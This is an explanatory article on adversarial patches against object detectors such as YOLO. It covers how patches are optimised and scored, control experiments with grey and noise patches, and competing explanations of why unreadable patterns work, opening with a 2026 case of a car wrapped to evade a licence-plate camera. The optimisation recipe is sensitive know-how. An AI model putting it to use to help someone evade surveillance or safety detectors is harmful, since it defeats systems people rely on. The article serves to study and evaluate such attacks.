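# Meaningless adversarial patches against object detectors, and whether an attack needs semantic content

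## What is an adversarial patch, and when is it meaningless?

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that, when placed in a scene, makes an object detector miss an object that is there or report one that is not. An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a score. The patch affects the software that processes the image, not the camera. Some patches look like a dog, a painting or a cartoon. Many others, including some very effective ones, look like nothing in particular. Researchers disagree about how such patterns work and whether recognisable content adds anything.

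In August 2026 the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of Swearingen's computer-generated patterns and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock Safety. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* (2026), the camera's software was over 90% confident that the bare car was a vehicle. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had wrapped the windows too. Swearingen puts the trigger threshold at 75% confidence. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen's verdict, "We proved it was effective", and Swearingen's statement that the patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors tried so far. Carscoops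 doesn't mention a test with a plain grey wrap over the same panels and windows, which would have shown how much of the result came from the pattern and how much from hiding the glass.

### How a detector arrives at its boxes

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked a detector called YOLOv2, whose output is simple enough to follow by hand. The network processes the image in a single pass and produces a coarse grid, 32 times smaller than the image on each side. An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell makes five predictions, so there are always 845 candidate boxes, even for a photograph of an empty wall. Each prediction is a row of numbers:

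x, y, w, h, p(object), p(class 1), p(class 2), …, p(class n)

The first four values give the position and size of the box. The fifth is the objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The rest are class scores, one for each kind of object in the training data.

YOLOv2 decides whether a box holds a person by multiplying the box's objectness score by its score for "person" and comparing the product with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8 stays, because the product is 0.72. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.3 without changing the person score, the product falls to 0.24 and the detector discards the box. A patch could also remove the box by lowering the person score. SSD, another detector, has no objectness score and treats "background" as one more class.

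A detector usually makes several neighbouring predictions for the same person, so the boxes that pass the threshold overlap. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best remaining box. Some recent detectors can skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two output branches, one of which learns to assign a single box to each object, so its output is already the final list. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of that model, lists YOLOv10 from 2024 as an earlier version that also skips suppression.

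Duplicate boxes make a person harder to hide from a detector. If a patch removes only the best box for a person, the second-best box, which non-maximum suppression would otherwise have deleted, takes its place. The patch has to push the score of every candidate box for that person below the detection threshold.

Other detectors work in two stages. Faster R-CNN, the usual example, first proposes regions of the image that might contain an object and then classifies each region.

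### What a patch does to the image

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, write the attack as an equation:

patched image = (1 − mask) × image + mask × patch

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A patch on someone's chest, for example, hides the shirt beneath it, which may itself lower the detector's confidence. Careful experiments therefore include an unoptimised control patch of the same size in the same place, which can be a grey, white or random square, or an ordinary picture.

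Most earlier adversarial examples added a faint perturbation to the whole image, with a cap on how far any pixel could move. With a cap of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel at 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. A patch can change a pixel to any value, but only inside the mask. According to *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019), people can see the patch but not the capped perturbation. A pattern can be visible and still have no meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people find no meaningful structure in a faint perturbation even when researchers magnify it until it is visible.

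Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) named the patch in *Adversarial Patch*, which targeted image classifiers, models that assign one label to a whole picture. They optimised a single visible sticker over many photographs, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes. In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The attacker needs a colour printer but no access to the camera or its files, whereas faintly perturbing every pixel usually requires access to the image itself.

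Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the sticker "toaster" and still find everything else in the picture. *DPatch* (2018) reports that the original technique failed against Faster R-CNN, which classifies about 20,000 regions per image, far more than a patch built for a single label can influence. *DPatch* instead attacks the box coordinates and the class scores together. With this method, a patch of 40 by 40 pixels could stop the detector from locating the objects in the image correctly.

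### Attack goals and how papers score them

Patch attacks on object detectors include hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object that is present, and appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is absent. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 patch attacks against 11 detectors, uses this division and describes appearing attacks as disguising the patch as a target object. The two goals can overlap, as in the targeted version of DPatch, which made the detector report the patch and ignore every other object in the image. Most of the published evidence concerns hiding people, so the Yaris case is a hiding attack on a less studied object.

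The most common measure of damage is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Lowering the score threshold makes the detector report more boxes, which raises recall and tends to reduce precision. AP summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. A stronger hiding attack produces a lower AP.

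An AP score shows how much a patch hurts detection only when compared with a baseline. Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the unpatched images as ground truth, so AP without a patch is 100% by definition. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, average AP with a plain grey patch is about 74%. An AP of 40% would therefore be a fall of 60 points in the first experiment and about 34 points in the second.

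Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack changes the detector's output as intended, but papers differ on what counts as success. The formula in *MVPatch* counts any change in the output. By that measure, an ordinary, non-adversarial picture scored 5.03% when volunteers held it in front of a camera.

Whether a person counts as hidden also depends on the score threshold. Zhou and colleagues set theirs at 0.75 for the camera tests, while Thys and colleagues used 0.4 when they counted how many people the detector still found. A person with a score of 0.6 is hidden in the first case and detected in the second. AP, on the other hand, can miss a drop in scores, because it depends on the ranking of the boxes and hardly at all on their absolute scores. If a patch lowers every person's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and no false box scores above 0.6, AP doesn't change, but a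 camera that triggers at 0.75 would stop triggering.

Results also depend on which detector the researchers test. In a white-box test, they attack the same detector whose gradients they used to make the patch (gradients are the rates at which the detector's scores change as each pixel changes). Transfer is the patch's effect on detectors that weren't used to make it. Zhou and colleagues optimised one patch against five versions of YOLO at once, without requiring it to look like anything. When I average their figures, AP with that patch was about 17% on those five detectors and about 39% on three others: Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv5. With the grey control patch, it was 75% and 72% respectively. The patch therefore transferred, but it was considerably less effective on the three detectors that weren't used to make it. The paper's "transferability score" doesn't show this difference because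 it averages over all eight detectors, including the five used to make the patch.

### What "meaningless" can refer to

Random noise is meaningless in the simplest sense, because nobody chose its pixels to do anything. Researchers use it as a control, and it is a weak attack. In an experiment by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2 still detected 87% of people when they wore a noise patch, compared with 26% when they wore the best optimised patch.

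A meaningless adversarial patch is an optimised pattern that people cannot recognise as anything. Optimisation usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the detector's score falls. Whether the result is meaningless depends on the viewer, since one person may see an animal in a shape that someone else takes for a blob.

Then there is the possibility that a pattern means nothing to the model, in the sense that it carries no evidence for any class. This is a fact about the detector. A researcher could check it without asking anyone what they see, for example by pasting the pattern onto a blank background and looking at the class scores. Optimised patches can fail this test badly. One that Thys and colleagues made by attacking the class score along with the objectness score ended up registering as a teddy bear. The sticker that Brown and colleagues made is a more extreme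 case. They compared it with a picture of a real toaster, pasted into the same kind of scenes, and the real toaster was far worse at producing the label "toaster". For those classifiers the optimised pattern was stronger evidence of a toaster than a toaster was. (It was not wholly illegible to people, either: *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* points out toaster-like features in it.)

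From here on, a meaningless patch is one that has been optimised against a detector and shows nothing a person can recognise. Random noise does not qualify, because it has not been optimised. A patch that is meaningless to people may still give the detector evidence for another class or against the presence of any object. A recognisable patch is also optimised, but people can see an object, a picture or a style in it. Some papers call such patches "meaningful".

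The distinction was there from the start, although nobody emphasised it. Brown and colleagues also produced a disguised sticker, made to resemble a tie-dye pattern and cut to the shape of a peace sign, and found that it kept much of its ability to fool the classifiers. Later attacks on detectors used both kinds of patch. Thys and colleagues optimised their patch with no constraints on its appearance except smooth transitions and printable colours. In 2021, Hu and colleagues used a generative model to make naturalistic patches, which resemble natural images.

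In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested "meaningful" and "meaningless" patches in separate experiments and compared both with grey and random-noise controls. In their own method, the two kinds differ in the weight the optimiser gives to resembling a chosen picture, which is 2.5 for a meaningful patch and 0 for a meaningless one. The label therefore describes how they made the patch, not what viewers saw in it. The optimiser could still produce a recognisable shape with the weight set to 0.

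## How is a meaningless patch made, and does it work by covering the object?

To make a patch, an attacker keeps the detector's network fixed and changes the image, whereas training adjusts the network to fit the images. Most attacks that hide people from detectors still follow the method that Thys and colleagues published in 2019.

### The optimisation, step by step

The patch starts as random pixel values. To decide where to place it, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on the Inria dataset, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and kept the boxes it drew around people. The photographs therefore need no human labels, and an attacker could use footage from the camera they hope to evade. Inria works well because it mostly shows people at full length. In larger collections such as COCO, a lone hand can be labeled "person", so there is no consistent place to put a patch.

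For each person in the image, the program then randomly rotates the current patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, changes its brightness and contrast, adds some noise, and pastes it onto the centre of the person. These changes imitate what happens when a camera films a printed patch. Without such variation, the patch can be very fragile. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained a patch against YOLOv3 at one fixed spot in the middle of the image, where it succeeded 95% of the time. Moving it by even one pixel reduced its success rate to about 18%. A patch trained at random positions reached 72%. Their printed patches hid objects from the detector only after they had also added random changes of colour, angle and size to the training.

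Next, the detector processes a batch of patched photographs, and the program finds the highest objectness score in each one. It then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each colour value in the patch would affect that score. The Adam optimisation algorithm uses the gradient to adjust all the values slightly to lower the score. This requires every operation between the patch and the score, including the rotation and rescaling, to allow the backward calculation. The cycle repeats with new photographs and new random changes. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026), the process took about three and a half hours per patch on a high-end consumer graphics card.

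Since only the highest score counts, each step targets one prediction per image. When that prediction drops below the runner-up, the runner-up becomes the new target, so the optimiser works through all the duplicate boxes. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) targets all the predictions at once. On its scale a positive score means a person, and its loss penalises every score above −1. The loss ignores lower scores, so the optimiser does not work on boxes that the detector would reject anyway.

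The starting pixels seem to matter little. Pavlitskaya and colleagues started patches from black, white, grey and two kinds of noise. They found no clear difference in the strength of the finished patches, though those started from one kind of noise reached that strength faster.

### The loss function

The quantity that the optimiser lowers, the loss, has three parts:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

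L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. The other two are penalties that help the patch survive printing, and α and β set their weight. The first is the non-printability score:

L_nps = Σ over patch pixels p of (min over printable colours c of |p − c|)

For each pixel, it measures the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and it adds up those distances. The second is the total variation, which compares each pixel with its neighbours in the next row and the next column:

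L_tv = Σ over i, j of √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²)

If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel between two white neighbours adds √2, or about 1.41. A pixel that matches both neighbours adds nothing. Random noise therefore scores higher than smooth shading.

Thys and colleagues set the two weights by trial. Zhou and colleagues used 0.01 for printability and 2.5 for smoothness, as did Woo and Lee (2026) in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. The smoothness penalty helps with optimisation as well as printing. Wu and colleagues point out that a high-resolution patch shrinks when the program pastes it onto a person, so some of its pixels almost never affect the image and receive almost no gradient. A small smoothness penalty makes those pixels change with their neighbours.

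No part of this formula rewards or forbids recognisable content. The printability score treats each pixel separately, so a portrait scores the same after its pixels are shuffled. Total variation depends only on neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine detail in a photograph of a face as much as in an abstract pattern with equally strong edges. A blank card in a printable colour would bring both penalties to zero. The remaining term, L_obj, depends on the picture only through the detector's response. The optimiser can therefore produce a recognisable shape if one lowers L_obj, but it will tend towards an unreadable pattern if that lowers L_obj further.

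Meaninglessness is therefore a by-product. A 300 by 300 pixel patch has 270,000 adjustable colour values, and only a tiny fraction of their possible combinations look like anything to a person. An attacker who wants a recognisable patch has to add something, such as the term Zhou and colleagues use to penalise distance from a chosen picture.

### Which score to attack

Thys and colleagues made patches with three versions of L_obj: the objectness score alone, the score for "person" alone, and the product of the two. The objectness patch was the strongest, with YOLOv2 still finding 26% of people, compared with 39% for the product patch and 78% for the class-score patch. The last figure was only about ten percentage points below the one for random noise. Lowering the class score also tended to make the detector label the person as another class, as the teddy-bear patch did. The researchers expected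 such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors not trained on that class.

These results are more relevant to the method's history than to its current practice, because the ranking comes from one detector and some newer detectors offer no such choice. YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues lowered its confidence in "person" directly. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) did the same with YOLO11 and YOLO26, and kept the smoothness and printability penalties. They also adapted the method to vision-language models, which produce a box in answer to a written prompt. For these models, the loss is the likelihood that the model starts to write a box.

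### Would a blank card work as well?

The detector may miss the person because the patch hides part of the torso, regardless of the patch's pattern. If so, a blank card of the same size should reduce detection about as much.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) tested this on six detectors in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. AP without a patch is 100% by construction, as in the 2019 tests. The last column gives the result for a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method against a YOLO detector.

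| Detector | Grey | White | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 69.63 | 75.03 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 74.93 | 73.75 | 22.51 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 66.45 | 78.91 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 72.48 | 76.71 | 12.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 59.66 | 75.74 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 65.40 | 73.00 | 39.41 |

Covering the object clearly does some harm, since the control patches lower the detectors' AP by 21 to 40 points. But covering cannot explain why, on YOLOv2, the optimised pattern lowers AP to 2% while a grey patch leaves it at 73%.

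On Faster R-CNN, by contrast, most of the damage could come from covering the object. The optimised patch lowers AP by 61 points, from 100% to 39%, but a plain grey patch lowers it by 38. Quoting only the 61-point fall would make the pattern seem to transfer much better than it does.

The controls in Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. Averaged over eight detectors, AP was 74.05% with a grey patch and 75.09% with random noise. These figures are not fully independent of *T-SEA* (2022), since the eight grey scores match its scores to the second decimal. *T-SEA* kept the covered area the same for every method. On YOLOv2, it reports 5.66% for the patch of Thys and colleagues, compared with 67.75% for grey and 68.52% for white.

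Comparing averages in this way mixes people whom the grey patch was enough to hide with people whom only the pattern hid. To separate them, Liang and colleagues keep only the images in which the detector still finds the person behind a grey patch of the same size in the same place. On these images, the optimised patch made YOLO11s fail 78% of the time, YOLO26s 65%, and RT-DETRv2, a transformer-based detector, 62%. YOLO-World, which matches parts of the image to a text description, failed only 18% of the time. All these tests were digital.

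Covering also lowers a newer detector's score relatively little. When Bayer and colleagues put grey patches on about half the people in their test images, YOLOv10's AP fell from 0.59 to 0.52. Their version of AP requires more accurate boxes, so even the clean score looks low. In their simplest series of tests, which included detectors trained to resist patches, optimised patches lowered AP by up to 0.16 more than grey ones did.

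The pattern still matters in front of a real camera, though less. Zhou and colleagues ran camera tests at several angles and distances. The patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded in 13.57% of the photographs, compared with about 5% for the ordinary picture. It succeeded in 63.46% when it faced the camera at one metre.

### Same cover, different result

In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues printed their best patch as a poster and photographed people holding it both the right way up and upside down. The upside-down poster performed poorly, although it hid as much of the body with the same colours and textures. They concluded that the patch exploits specific behaviour that the detector has learned, and that a pattern of roughly similar shapes would not work. The patch that failed after moving by one pixel also suggests that the effect does not come from covering the object, since such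 a small shift hardly changes what the patch covers.

A bold pattern on the chest is also not enough by itself to hide a person from a detector. Liang and colleagues tested six detectors on photographs that included people in shirts whose patterns other researchers had optimised against older detectors. All six found every one of those people.

Some patches hide objects without covering them. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, made patches that blind YOLO to a chosen category without overlapping any object of interest. They attribute this to context, since a detector that processes the whole image in one pass also uses an object's surroundings to recognise it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) likewise kept its patches away from the objects. The earlier DPatch attack put its patch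 in the top left corner of the image, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the attack cut YOLO's mean AP over all classes from 65.70% to 0.02%. Mean AP also falls when a detector reports false objects, so this drop doesn't measure hiding alone.

There is similar evidence for vehicles seen from above. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests the strips worked best, reducing the objectness score by 85.51% on average without covering the car. But when the patches were printed, the roof patch worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being visible to the camera more consistently.

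### Why an ordinary picture does more than noise

As a further control, Zhou and colleagues pasted on the ordinary picture that their recognisable patches imitate, without optimising it. Average AP was 65.70%, about eight points lower than with grey and nine lower than with noise. This might suggest that recognisable content has some effect of its own.

The effect varies a lot between detectors, though. On YOLOv3-tiny, the picture lowered AP by 24 points more than grey did. The difference was one point on Faster R-CNN and between five and nine points on the other six detectors. Without YOLOv3-tiny, the picture's average advantage over grey falls to about six points.

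Wu and colleagues ran a similar control with part of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which they chose because it looks like their strongest patch. It lowered AP by 5 to 13 points more than random noise on all eight of their detectors. It also lowered AP more than plain grey on the four YOLO models, but slightly less on the four versions of Faster R-CNN. Across all eight detectors, AP averages about 51% with the painting and 52% with grey. Much of the painting's lead over noise therefore comes from noise being an unusually weak cover.

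The remainder could come from content. A picture of a flower may give the detector evidence for a class other than "person", and the detector may draw separate boxes around painted people. But the remainder could equally come from simpler properties. When a patch shrinks to fit a person in the image, neighbouring noise pixels blend towards grey, while a picture's larger shapes and colour contrasts survive. A scrambled version of the picture, with similar colours and edges but no recognisable object, would help to separate these explanations.

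Either way, the effect is much smaller than that of optimisation. The patch that Wu and colleagues optimised against YOLOv2 left average AP at about 18%, while the painting that resembles it left AP at 51%, so resembling an effective patch evidently does not make a patch effective.

### Patch size

Bigger patches hide people better. Hu and colleagues varied the size of a patch relative to the person and measured AP on YOLOv4-tiny. At a scale of 0.05, the patch did almost nothing, and AP was 95.04%. AP fell to 74.60% at a scale of 0.1, 17.27% at 0.2, and 1.64% at 0.3. People who filled more than a fifth of the image were harder to hide, and AP for them was still 13.50% at a scale of 0.3.

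A bigger patch hides more of the body but also gives the attacker more image pixels to work with, so this steep curve doesn't show that the patch works by covering. The experiment used one of their naturalistic patches and had no plain patches of matching sizes, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

An adversarial pattern becomes more effective as it grows, beyond the effect of covering more of the object. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared how many objects YOLOv3 found with an adversarial patch and with a white patch of the same size in the same place. They scored the attack by the percentage drop in that count, so a fall from four objects to one scores 75%. In images of 416 by 416 pixels, patches smaller than 60 by 60 never scored above 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, which is under 6% of the image, the score passed 90%, and larger patches added little. The test used only eight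 images, so the exact numbers are rough. But Liang and colleagues, who tested 331 images and discounted every failure that a grey patch also caused, also found that success generally rose with size.

### Objects other than people

Nearly all these controls involve people, and covering can matter far more for other objects. Wu and colleagues tested patches on the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset. For people, a grey patch reduced AP from 83.3% to 35.8%, and an optimised patch reduced it to 5.5%. For aeroplanes, grey alone reduced AP from 77.5% to 3.0%, and the same optimised patch only brought it down to 2.0%. A patch optimised to hide horses left their AP at 27.9%, higher than the 22.7% with plain grey, but the patch optimised for people reduced it to 8.3%, so a pattern can help there too.

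For cars, a plain grey cover reduced AP from 86.5% to 19.6%, and the patch optimised for people reduced it to 10.7%. Since the plain cover caused most of the drop, the lack of a grey-wrap test is a serious gap in the Yaris demonstration.

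## Why does a detector respond to a pattern people cannot read?

The comparisons with grey and noise patches show that the pattern matters, but not why. Four explanations have some evidence: many tiny effects add up to a large one, detectors use an object's surroundings, models rely on predictive details that people don't notice, and the patch gives the detector evidence for something other than a person. More than one can be true of the same patch. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so it applies to detectors only by analogy.

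### Many small effects add up

Take a patch of 60 by 60 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 inputs. Now imagine a very simple detector that calculates the objectness of one box from a weighted sum:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₈₀₀x₁₀₈₀₀

objectness = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Half the weights are +0.002 and half are −0.002, in no order a person would notice. The term b represents the rest of the image. Suppose s is 2.94 when the patch is mid-grey, with every x at 0.5. The objectness is then 0.95.

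Changing one value from 0.5 to 0 or 1 moves s by only 0.001. But an attacker who knows the weights can set each value to 0 where its weight is positive and to 1 where its weight is negative. Every change then lowers s, and together the changes lower it by 10,800 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 10.8, which reduces the objectness to about 0.0004.

Random noise has almost no effect on s because the increases and decreases from individual values mostly cancel. If each value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.289, and s typically changes by 0.002 × 0.289 × √10,800, or about 0.06.

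| Pattern on the patch | Change in s | Objectness |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | typically 0.06 up or down | about 0.95 |
| Matched to the weights | −10.8 | 0.0004 |
| The matched values, shuffled | typically 0.1 up or down | about 0.95 |
| Matched, but no value moves more than 8/255 from grey | −0.68 | 0.91 |

To a person, the matched pattern and its shuffled version both look like coloured speckle. The last row shows how much a patch gains from being free to use the full range of colours. A faint perturbation of the same area would have little effect, which is why attacks that use faint perturbations usually spread them over the whole image. The match doesn't have to be perfect. With a third of the values set the wrong way, the objectness would still drop to about 0.34, which leaves an attacker some room to meet other requirements, such as printable colours.

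The example is much simpler than a real attack. It has one box, while a real patch has to suppress every candidate box for the person. It also fixes the patch in place, so each value is always multiplied by the same weight. In real training the patch moves, turns and shrinks, and a speckle matched pixel by pixel would soon stop lining up with the weights. Something similar happened when Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at a single spot and then moved it by one pixel. Most importantly, a real detector isn't a weighted sum, and the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

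Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation for classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one above, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the digits wrong. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. A person looking at the pattern of signs would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

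The same method worked on a deeper network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on such digits reduced that error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the arithmetic, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so training with it does little to protect the network against a pattern that does.

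Later papers cast doubt on the linear account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, but the slope differs between regions. The linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they do not. The path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also points to experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. Small effects can still add up across several regions, but the total is no longer a simple sum of 10,800 equal pushes.

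The number of inputs also can't explain why some detectors are much harder to fool than others. In tests by Liang and colleagues, YOLO-World resisted optimised patches far better than YOLO11s, although both take a great many pixel values as input. The difference must come from how the models process those values.

### A patch can affect boxes it does not touch

Each score a detector produces depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. This region is small in a shallow network but can span the whole image in a deep one like YOLOv2, so a patch in one corner can influence the score of a box in the middle.

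Saha and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate this effect. They put a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the top left corner, where it did not overlap any object of the target category. They optimised one patch for each of the 20 categories in Pascal VOC, attacking the class score but not objectness, and ignored any false boxes on the patch itself. On new images, mean AP fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. In a companion test with a separate patch for every image, white and random-noise patches in the same corner did no harm.

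They then changed how much context the detector could use. In one version of YOLOv2, they cut the later filters to a single pixel, which shrinks the receptive field. They trained a second version on images with objects pasted into unrelated scenes. For a third, they added a penalty during training whenever anything outside an object's box influenced its score.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Mean AP, no patch | Mean AP, corner patch |
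|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Objects pasted out of context | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Single-pixel filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 |

Each restriction on context weakened the attack. The most drastic one stopped it but also made the detector much worse. The penalty is more informative because it nearly halved the damage while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than a point.

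The effect varies widely between categories. The corner patch reduced AP for aeroplanes from 79.25% to 29.66%, but for people only from 75.41% to 65.2%, and it hardly affected dining tables. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, it reduced AP for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. Context alone can therefore hide some people, but a patch on the body has a much larger effect on YOLOv2.

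Two other attacks have far larger reported effects from a distance, but they are weaker evidence about context. The *DPatch* attack trains a patch as if it were the only object in the picture. A patch in a corner of the image reduced the mean AP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%, or to 0.98% when the patch also had to register as a particular class. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter object that the method never limits the patch's pixels to colours that can exist. For example, a value of 3 on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot be printed or displayed. When they ran the method on YOLOv3 with valid colours and random positions, mean AP fell only from 55.4% to 39.6%.

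Lee and Kolter attribute the weak result to the loss. It treats the patch as the only object, so it mostly rewards detection of the patch, which the detector can achieve while still finding everything else. Their method instead raises the detector's error on the real objects, so every part of the grid that contains one contributes. With valid colours, it lowered mean AP to 13.8%. But they placed the patch at random, so it could cover objects in some images, and unlike Saha and colleagues, they didn't discount false boxes on the patch.

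Printed patches do not always work at a distance. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections in front of a webcam, but it had less effect on objects farther away and sometimes had to be larger. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes patches meant to attract false detection boxes and suppress detections of neighbouring objects. In drone footage, a patch four feet square on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect, and the researchers found no frame in which their printed patches worked as intended.

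Transformer-based detectors also combine information from distant parts of an image, so a patch placed away from an object should in principle be able to affect its detection. Liang and colleagues' attack on RT-DETRv2 does not test this, because they placed the patches on the person.

Context explains how far away a patch can affect detections, but not why one pattern in the corner works when a white patch or a noise patch has no effect.

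### Models use details that people do not see

A pattern that is meaningless to people may contain features that help a model recognise objects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue this for classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so it does not favour a dog's ears over a faint regularity in the pixels if both predict "dog" equally well.

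They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label with a change that people barely see.

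To show that classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look entirely wrong to people. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then file it under "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on it from scratch, and tested that classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

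The second classifier learned something useful from the alterations, which should not have happened if they had merely exploited quirks of the first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the normal set. In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, for example that every dog becomes a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

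Other researchers soon questioned what the second classifier had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that traces of ordinary, robust features in the alterations could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its visible content would lead a classifier to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to correctly labelled ones. Some of the original result may therefore arise because models can generally learn from another model's errors.

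*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the strongest counterexample, using alterations designed to fool one classifier and no other. The optimiser pushed the target classifier towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar classifiers on the right one. The resulting images fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. A new model also learned almost nothing from these images. In the fixed-rule experiment, it scored 2.5% on correctly labelled images, compared with 23.7% for a model trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

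Some adversarial examples are thus bugs specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

Whether an attack finds bugs or features seems to depend on how much it may change each pixel. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether each adversarial image also shifted their output. They counted an image as a bug if it barely did. When no pixel could move by more than 1/255, bugs made up 64.3% of the successful examples. The share was 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about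 86% of images made to fool only one network went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false label.

Patches should rely mostly on features. An attacker can change a patch's pixels without limit, and the usual training method rotates, rescales and recolours the patch at every step, which would eliminate fragile patterns. But this is an extrapolation from classifiers and faint perturbations, since nobody in this debate tested a patch on a detector.

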